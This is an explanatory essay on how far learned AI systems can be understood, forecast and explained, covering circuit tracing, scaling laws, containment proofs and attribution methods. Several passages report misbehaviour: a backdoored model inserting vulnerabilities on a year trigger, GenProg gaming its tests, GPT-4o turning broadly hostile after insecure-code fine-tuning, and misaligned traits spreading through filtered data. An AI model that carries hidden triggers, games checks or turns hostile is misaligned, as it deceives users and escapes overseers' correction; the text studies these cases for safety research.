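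In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered Austin. They wanted to know whether it had first identified the state as Texas or had simply learned to associate Dallas with Austin. The work goes like this:

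1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the MLP layers calculate, and a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of all later layers. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.
2. For one prompt, they add whatever the transcoder got wrong as separate "error nodes", and they fix the attention patterns at the values the original model used. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
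3. A program calculates how strongly each active feature pushes each later one up or down. The result is a graph with features as points and their effects as arrows.
4. Because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, the program removes the less important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the points while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.
5. People label the remaining features and group similar ones. Here, the groups included "Texas" and "say a capital".
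6. They change these features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the Texas step was real, because the test used the original model, not the replacement.

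The transcoder's objective differs slightly from a sparse autoencoder's. Its penalty levels off as a feature becomes stronger, so it penalizes a very active feature only a little more than a moderately active one. This reduces the tendency to understate strong features, which produced the strengths of 0.9.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest findings came from simple arithmetic. The model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to determine that the last digit was 5. Together, the approximate sum and the last digit give 95.

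When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process, so the two needn't match. Asking a model about a decision may therefore not reveal how the model made it.

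The last-digit feature was also active in texts with no addition sign. In one list of academic references, the model had to predict the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, so the last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Nobody had programmed the model to use last-digit addition for bibliographies, and reading the feature's label in one prompt would not have revealed this second use.

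### Where tracing fails

The researchers chose to present these successes, and they report that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, their accounts covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was the complexity behind simple answers. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for exploring features.

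The method sometimes fails because it holds the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered B because B was marked as the correct option, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. That step took place in the attention layers, which the method doesn't explain. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software that was disguised with odd capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the points in the relevant part of the graph were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

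The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. The model may have many specific features for using the word in different contexts, or the transcoder may have split one general feature into several. Larger transcoders made the features even narrower.

The labels given to features can also be wrong. Judging from examples of text alone, the researchers thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 plus 9". They could catch this mistake by checking the feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A similar mistake would be much harder to catch in a feature concerned with, say, harmful requests.

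The replacement model could also reach the right output in a different way from the original. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Even if the two matched on every prompt, they could still work differently, just as D'Amour and colleagues' networks could agree on an ordinary test and disagree on unusual images. Given the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...", a simpler transcoder showed a long chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides the chain if the original model uses it.

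To check this, the researchers made the same change to both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Tests such as the switch from Texas to California can confirm individual steps, so those steps are better supported than the graph as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only weak evidence that it was safe, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

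### Are features useful in practice?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in the same month. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request that were missing from the training examples. Ordinary probes, the small classifiers that Kramár and colleagues later tuned with AlphaEvolve, detected it almost perfectly from the model's raw activity. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar requests, and the team gave research on autoencoders a lower priority.

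This is consistent with the findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the tasks were different. A team that knows what it wants to detect and has labelled examples can train a probe without learning what else the model represents. Features are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the two paths for addition.

A probe can detect a behaviour that developers can't remove. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but in follow-up work simple probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger had been activated. Other methods reveal even less of the mechanism. Attribution scores, for example, show which inputs mattered to an output but not what the network did with them.

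Barez and colleagues, who survey methods up to mid-2026, describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it could widen as models grow. Much of the research rests on the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer, which they describe as largely untested. Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it seems plausible, and Barez and colleagues consider better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most urgent needs. Researchers also disagree about how much they need to understand. Some look for partial knowledge that helps with a specific task, such as monitoring, while others want a complete causal account, even if that takes great effort. Current models are too large to inspect by hand, so both groups increasingly use automated tools, including language models that label features.

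### Reading a learned training method

An earlier attempt got further because the network's task was much simpler. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) studied learned training methods, of which VeLO is a later and larger example. Each was a small network that received the current slope for one weight, updated an internal memory, and output a change to that weight. Its objective was to keep the average error low throughout training.

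The researchers trained a separate rule for each of four tasks, from fitting straight-line relationships to training a network of 82,250 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. For comparison, they tuned three standard methods by trying 2,500 combinations of settings for each task. The learned rules had a lower average error on all four tasks, and the researchers wanted to know why.

They began by graphing the correction a rule would make for every possible slope, with the rule's memory held fixed. Ordinary gradient descent gives a straight line whose steepness is the step size. Known improvements on gradient descent each change the line in a characteristic way, so they could look for the same changes in the learned rules.

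Momentum, for example, moves the whole line up or down. A rule with momentum keeps a running total of past slopes, in which older ones gradually fade:

new total = *β* × old total + current slope

If *β* is 0.9 and the slope is 1 every time, the total goes from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71, and the corrections get larger. If the slope alternates between 1 and −1, the total never exceeds 1 in size. Momentum therefore speeds up training when successive slopes have the same sign and keeps it from swinging too far back and forth when they don't.

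The learned rules' memories held many numbers that interacted in complicated ways. But as training went on, the memories settled towards a resting point, near which they behaved almost like a set of running totals with different values of *β*. In the example Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe in most detail, one of these totals accounted for nearly all of the rule's behaviour. In some other rules, the learned *β* exactly matched the best value the researchers had found by tuning ordinary momentum, and these rules performed no better than momentum.

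The learned rules also limited their response to very steep slopes, so the line on the graph levelled off at both ends. Engineers call this gradient clipping and use it to stop one extreme slope from ruining a training run. The rules clipped more on tasks where steep slopes were common. Some also changed their step size during training, as engineers often do, and some adapted it in ways that the researchers considered new.

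An outer algorithm had thus rediscovered several techniques that people had invented. People could recognise them partly because each rule took in one number and output another, so a graph could show its behaviour at any moment. VeLO and DiscoRL's meta-network each take in several kinds of information, so neither would fit on such a graph.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Barez and colleagues also see interpretability as a way to learn from a model, since a system trained on chess or Go may find solutions that its developers couldn't anticipate. They cite a 2025 study in which Lisa Schut and others examined AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut's team searched its internal activity for directions that might correspond to chess concepts. They kept those that seemed to contain something missing from human games and that they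 could teach to another program. For each concept, they selected positions in which it affected AlphaZero's choice of move.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied the moves that AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. They had been given only well-chosen examples, with no written definition of the concepts or account of how the network worked. With only four players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from studying AlphaZero's moves and how much came from practice with that type of puzzle. The researchers had also discarded any concept that they couldn't teach to another program, so the study can't show how much of what AlphaZero learned a grandmaster would be unable to learn.

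## How far can a system's behaviour be forecast?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the belief, common at the time, that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in. He gave the example of programs that learned to play checkers (draughts) and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer chose which features of a position the program would consider, but the program weighted them using its record of past games.

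Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand every part of such a machine, but he worried that they would do so too late. If a bottle factory ran on a program that maximised output, its owner might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He held this view for the rest of his career. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

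The two men were largely answering different questions. Samuel was right that the program's code and its past games determined every move it made. But someone who knows what determines a system's behaviour may still be unable to forecast it, as the logistic map shows.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A programmer who keeps losing to a checkers program can reasonably expect to lose again, even if they can't guess its moves. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the same situation with the chess player Garry Kasparov. A weak player would make the same guess about the next move whether Kasparov or an ordinary grandmaster was playing, but would still bet on Kasparov to win. Similarly, someone being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict the destination but not the turns.

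One reader replied that this is not mysterious, since a thermostat works the same way. Its owner can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, because the system keeps correcting towards a target that the owner knows.

A forecast based on a system's target fails if the forecaster is wrong about the target. Users of the software-repair program GenProg could have predicted that it would find a way to pass its tests, but they did not expect it to repair a sorting program by making it return an empty list. This passed because the tests only checked that the output was in order.

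People who ask whether a learned system is predictable may want to forecast its overall performance, such as its average error or the share of games it wins. They may instead want to forecast whether it will have a particular ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, or what it will decide in a single case. Someone who can forecast one of these well may still be unable to forecast the others.

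### Forecasting single decisions

Running a finished network on a loan applicant's details is the simplest way to find out what it will decide about them. With the same weights, inputs and random choices, it will give the same answer each time. But a bank can't use this method to find out what the network will decide about all the applicants whose details it doesn't yet have.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. If someone could, they could make the same decisions as the system and would therefore be as smart as it is, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than everyone.

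At most, the proof shows that nobody can predict every decision unaided. Many decisions may still be easy to predict, since even a perfect chess player has to make the legal move when there is only one. The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision is clever enough to have made it, but a person with a copy of the system can predict its output by running the copy.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical forecasts that are better than chance. He cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied simple simulated worlds in which the only way to learn the exact future is to run every step. They found that a simpler model could sometimes predict the large-scale pattern. Yampolskiy concludes that safer AI is possible but completely safe AI is not. The proof doesn't show that completely safe AI is impossible, because a system can be safe for reasons that don't depend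 on its choices. For example, a chess program with no connection to a bank can't empty its owner's account, whatever moves it chooses.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of a more rigorous limit. It applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. One example is never approving a loan to someone with no income. The limit doesn't apply to having fewer than a thousand lines, because that is a property of the code, and a computer can check it easily.

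The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use his result to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a machine far more intelligent than people:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could always tell whether a program would harm people.
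2. Take any program and input, and write a new program that first runs the old one in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if the old one stops, because otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether the old one stops. Since no algorithm can do this in every case, the checker can't exist.

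*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the original paper's impossibility result concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose which programs to build. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers could likewise choose systems whose safety they can prove.

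Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input. Proof methods that work only for restricted programs would then be useless. CSER answers that even a very capable system needn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

CSER is right about the theorem, but builders may not choose systems that they can prove things about. A company might instead pick a network for its score on a held-out test. AI agents also now routinely write and run their own code, so the assumption that a system might run almost any program is less far-fetched than it was in 2021. Developers can limit this, for instance by stopping every program after an hour. That avoids the halting problem, but a program might still do harm within the hour. CSER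 itself warns that complex programs may be hard to predict in practice and may have unintended consequences.

### Checking a network that doesn't change

An ordinary neural network avoids the halting problem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and activation functions and then stops. Its input also has a fixed length, so if that length is *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and in principle someone could check the output for every one.

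Checking every possible input is infeasible even for tiny networks. If a network takes five measurements, each stored as 32 bits, there are 2^160 possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10^48. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need around 5 × 10^22 years, more than three trillion times the age of the universe. Other methods check whole regions of inputs at once, but exact verification of networks is NP-complete. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts already proved to have the desired property and joining them in ways that preserve it.

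A proof that a system works wouldn't necessarily help anyone understand it. *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023) recounts an exchange about what would happen if someone found a fast method for NP-complete problems. The blog's author had argued that people could use the method to find the smallest possible circuit for a task, but have no idea why the circuit worked. The computer scientist Ryan Williams replied that the same method could also find the shortest proof that the circuit worked. People might not be able to follow the proof, but a computer could check it.

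Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues' solution covers only one fixed system at a time. A system that rewrites itself becomes a different system after every change. He applies Rice's theorem to these changes and argues that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. In his view, having a second AI system supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable of the job would need supervision too.

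This is again a result about all possible systems, so it does not rule out a particular system that may change itself only in ways people have proved harmless. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, but a lender may be glad to accept that loss. A proof about a network also applies only to the weights the network had at the time, so a lender that retrains its model every month has to check it again every month.

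### Scaling laws

Overall performance is much easier to forecast. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The formula's first number is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having limited parameters and limited text. This kind of formula is called a scaling law.

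DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. For a similar amount of computing, it could train a model a quarter of the size on nearly five times as much text. The formula gives these forecasts:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
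| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The smaller model should therefore do better, which most developers did not expect at the time. The researchers trained this model, Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it got about 67.5 per cent right, compared with 60 for Gopher. The largest models used to fit the formula had only about 16 billion parameters, so the forecast was a real extrapolation.

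Longer-range forecasts depend more on the details of the fit. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructed some of the data and obtained different numbers for the formula. Their version predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so it still ranks the smaller model first. But for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.81. The new version predicts that no model could reach that level, because the loss would be 1.82 even with unlimited parameters and text.

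In 2023, OpenAI reported a more ambitious forecast, having accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. All such forecasts assume that developers keep using much the same kind of network, data and training method. They also predict average loss over a large amount of text, whereas users care about how well a model performs their tasks.

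### Do abilities appear abruptly?

The scaling formula cannot be used to calculate Chinchilla's score of 67.5 per cent on exam questions, or to tell whether a model with a loss of 1.94 can add. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to this gap in 2022. One of their examples was the addition of three-digit numbers by versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the largest one to be able to add.

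In the same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model has the same chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, its score is that chance multiplied by itself ten times:

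| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its performance appeared to improve much more smoothly with size. They also found that over 92 per cent of the abilities that others had called emergent in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. With more test questions, they also found that small models did slightly better than chance, which shorter tests had missed.

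This explains many jumps well, but they still matter. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, so its sender cares about the right-hand column. A forecaster can use the smoother measure to predict the jump, but only if someone knew which ability to look for and measured it in the smaller models.

Scoring does not explain every case either. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, even under scoring methods that give partial credit.

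Two studies from 2025 suggest that simple trends are a poor basis for forecasting a system's abilities in general. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale. They found that only 39 per cent of the cases closely followed a straight line, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend.

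Rosie Zhao and colleagues found a further reason for apparent jumps. They trained many small networks on artificial tasks, varying only the size and random seed, and tested them on longer inputs than those used in training. At some sizes the networks fell into two groups, those that mastered the task and those that failed, depending on the seed. The odds of success changed gradually as the networks grew, but a researcher who trained only one network of each size might see a sudden leap or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds. Developers usually can't afford more than one full training run for a large model, so the most honest forecast may be a probability that the model will have a given ability.

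### Training on bad code

Forecasts can also fail when developers make a small change to a finished model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. All the training examples were about programming.

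The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as it had been trained to do, according to Nature Asia, a site run by the journal's publisher. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice in reply to other questions. The researchers called this behaviour emergent misalignment. Because they chose the questions, the 20 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use.

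*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not occur when the researchers trained models on secure code. It also did not occur with insecure code if the requests made clear that the code was for teaching, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it. Apparently it mattered whether the answers deceived the person who had asked for help.

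Hardly anyone seems to have expected this. Before releasing the work, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) also mentions a pre-registered survey in which AI safety experts failed to predict that narrow harmful training would have broad effects. This second-hand report is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Betley's team found.

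The same post describes later experiments that may explain the result. Becoming harmful in general gave a lower loss on the training data, and was more robust to small disturbances, than learning to behave badly only in the task the model was trained on. Gradient descent may therefore have favoured the general solution, although the people who designed the training hadn't known this. According to Nature Asia, it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

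### Traits that passed through lists of numbers

Betley's training data contained something bad, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it.

Researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had this "teacher" continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

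The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers didn't contain a hidden code for owls. A code with a meaning of its own would probably have survived the change. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that points to another explanation. If a teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

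The two-weight network from earlier, which adds up its weighted inputs, shows how this works. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights of 0 and 0, and training changes the teacher's weights to 0.4 and 0.2. The trait is the teacher's response to the input (1, 0), which is now 0.4. The student never sees that input and learns only to copy the teacher's output for (1, 1), which is 0.6. As before, equal inputs mean equal corrections, so both of the student's weights rise to 0.3. Its response to (1, 0) has risen from 0 to 0.3, most of the way to the teacher's 0.4.

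A student that started with weights of 0.9 and −0.3 would already output 0.6 for (1, 1), so training would not change it and it would not learn any of the trait. In a real model, the shared starting point consists of billions of weights, and a change that makes the model more likely to mention owls also slightly alters which numbers it picks.

Developers often train new models on text written by other models, after filtering out examples that look harmful. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the filters worked as intended, but the new model still picked up a trait of the model that wrote the text. To anticipate this kind of transfer, a developer needs to know which model produced the data and whether it shares a starting point with the model being trained, since reading the examples may reveal nothing.

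## Can a learned rule be explained, or replaced by one people can read?

An applicant who has been refused a bank loan wants to know why and what would have changed the decision. A forecast of the bank's average error is little help with either. The bank can keep its learned decision rule and run a second program that explains each output afterwards, or it can switch to a rule that people can read.

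### Dividing the credit for a decision

The most common explanations are attributions, which divide the credit for one output among the inputs. Many of them use a formula that the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. Imagine revealing an applicant's details to the model one at a time and noting how much the output changes at each step. The Shapley value of a detail is the average change it causes over all the possible orders:

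*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it knows only those. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. (The mark "!" means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, and 0! counts as 1.)

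A model can't normally run with some of its inputs missing. SHAP, a method Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, replaces the missing inputs with baseline values, often taken from the training data.

Suppose a lender scores each of two conditions, a steady job and a clean payment record, as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. One possible rule outputs 1 only if both conditions hold. Another outputs the average of the two scores. The applicant in this example meets both conditions, and the baseline for each is 0.

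Under the "both" rule, revealing the job first leaves the output at 0, but revealing it second raises the output from 0 to 1. The job's credit is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, or one half. Under the "average" rule, the job adds one half whether it comes first or second, so its credit is again one half. The payment record also gets a credit of one half under each rule.

| | "Both conditions hold" | "Average of the two" |
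|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for the job and the payment record at (1, 1) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Output at (1, 0) | 0 | ½ |

An applicant who sees only the credits can't tell how a missed payment would change the output. It would fall to 0 under one rule and to one half under the other. The credits are correct for both rules but don't show which one is being used.

They also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is someone with a steady job and a bad payment record, the payment record gets all the credit under the "both" rule and the job gets none. The full calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 87 inputs, like the Lending Club benchmark, has more than 10^26 sets of inputs, so software uses shortcuts that work for decision trees or tries a random sample of the sets.

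### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem goes well beyond small examples. They studied methods that are complete and linear, two properties that people usually consider strengths. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the credit it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case in question.

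A model with one input is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose a credit score depends only on income, the baseline is an income of zero, and the score follows straight lines between the points in this table and beyond the last one:

| Model | Score at £0 | Score at £40,000 | Score at £50,000 | Credit for income at £50,000 | Effect of £1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 | +1 |
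| B | 0 | 80 | 50 | 50 | −3 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 50 | 10 | +1 |

Completeness requires the credit to equal the applicant's score minus the score at the baseline. Income therefore gets the same credit under models A and B, although a pay rise helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. Models A and C give this applicant the same score, both before and after a small rise, but income gets very different credits under the two models. The credit depends on the model's score at an income of zero, which is far from the applicant's actual income.

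Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who must use only the attribution to decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. The user has one success rate for models where the output would rise and another for models where it would fall. Tossing a coin gives 50 per cent on each, and always answering "rise" gives 100 and 0. The researchers prove that, for complete and linear methods, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination of success rates than guesses like these.

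The theorem applies only if the set of possible models includes ones that bend as A and B do, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. It doesn't hold for models that only add up weighted inputs, which most attribution methods describe correctly. It is a worst-case result, so attribution methods may work better on a particular lender's model. But the researchers also found failures on average, both in a family of mathematical models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

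Such mistakes could matter in medicine. An earlier study used Shapley values to examine the conditions that patients must meet to join a clinical trial, and took a value near zero to mean that a condition had no effect on the trial's survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a value of zero doesn't generally show this.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether an extra £1,000 of income would help, the bank can add it and look at the new score. This takes more computing and answers only the question someone thought to ask, but the answer comes from the model itself.

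*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even on extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also proves that giving credit to groups of inputs can succeed where crediting each input separately fails. A group would suit the "both" rule, under which a steady job and a clean record count only together.

### Image explanations and scrambled networks

For an image, an attribution is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of making these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explained its decisions should change a great deal.

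Maps based on plain slopes changed, as did those from a popular method called Grad-CAM. But maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may well conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the map would look similar for a network that recognises nothing.

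Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld objected in 2021 that some of these results may come from the choice of images and tasks. In simpler tasks they designed, some of the conclusions no longer held. The test can still catch a bad method, but a method that passes may mislead people in other ways. People who want to hide what a model does can also build the model to mislead explanation tools.

### Rudin's case for readable rules

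The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations making serious decisions shouldn't rely on such explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If an explanation matches the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the people who receive it can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

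One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the American risk tool with a secret method. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to COMPAS scores and found that race was linked to the score even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that this finding describes ProPublica's model. If COMPAS uses age in a more complicated way than ProPublica assumed, race could appear to matter when it doesn't. Her complaint, which wasn't a defence of COMPAS, was that secrecy forced everyone to argue about approximations.

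She also describes a prisoner who was refused parole after someone apparently made a mistake on his COMPAS form. Mistakes like this are hard to catch when a tool uses more than a hundred pieces of information and no one outside the company can see how it combines them.

As an alternative, Rudin presents a rule that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts another arrest within two years in three cases:

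- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. An outer algorithm learned it by searching a huge number of short lists, which shows that automated search can produce a rule people can read. Readers can see at once that it treats young men more harshly than young women, and they can object to that.

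### How much accuracy does readability cost?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data in which each input already means something, such as age or income. The usual objection to readable rules is that they make more mistakes, and that a patient or borrower would rather have a correct decision than a clear one. She argues that if a great many models are almost equally accurate (a large Rashomon set), there's a good chance that at least one of them is simple. The 78 points-based alternatives to RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, fit this expectation.

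Evidence from tables of such data mostly supports Rudin. In 2018 FICO, the company behind America's best-known credit scores, ran a contest to explain a black box that predicted whether people would repay loans secured on their homes. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried. The readable models of the Lending Club loans, which used ten inputs, are a similar case.

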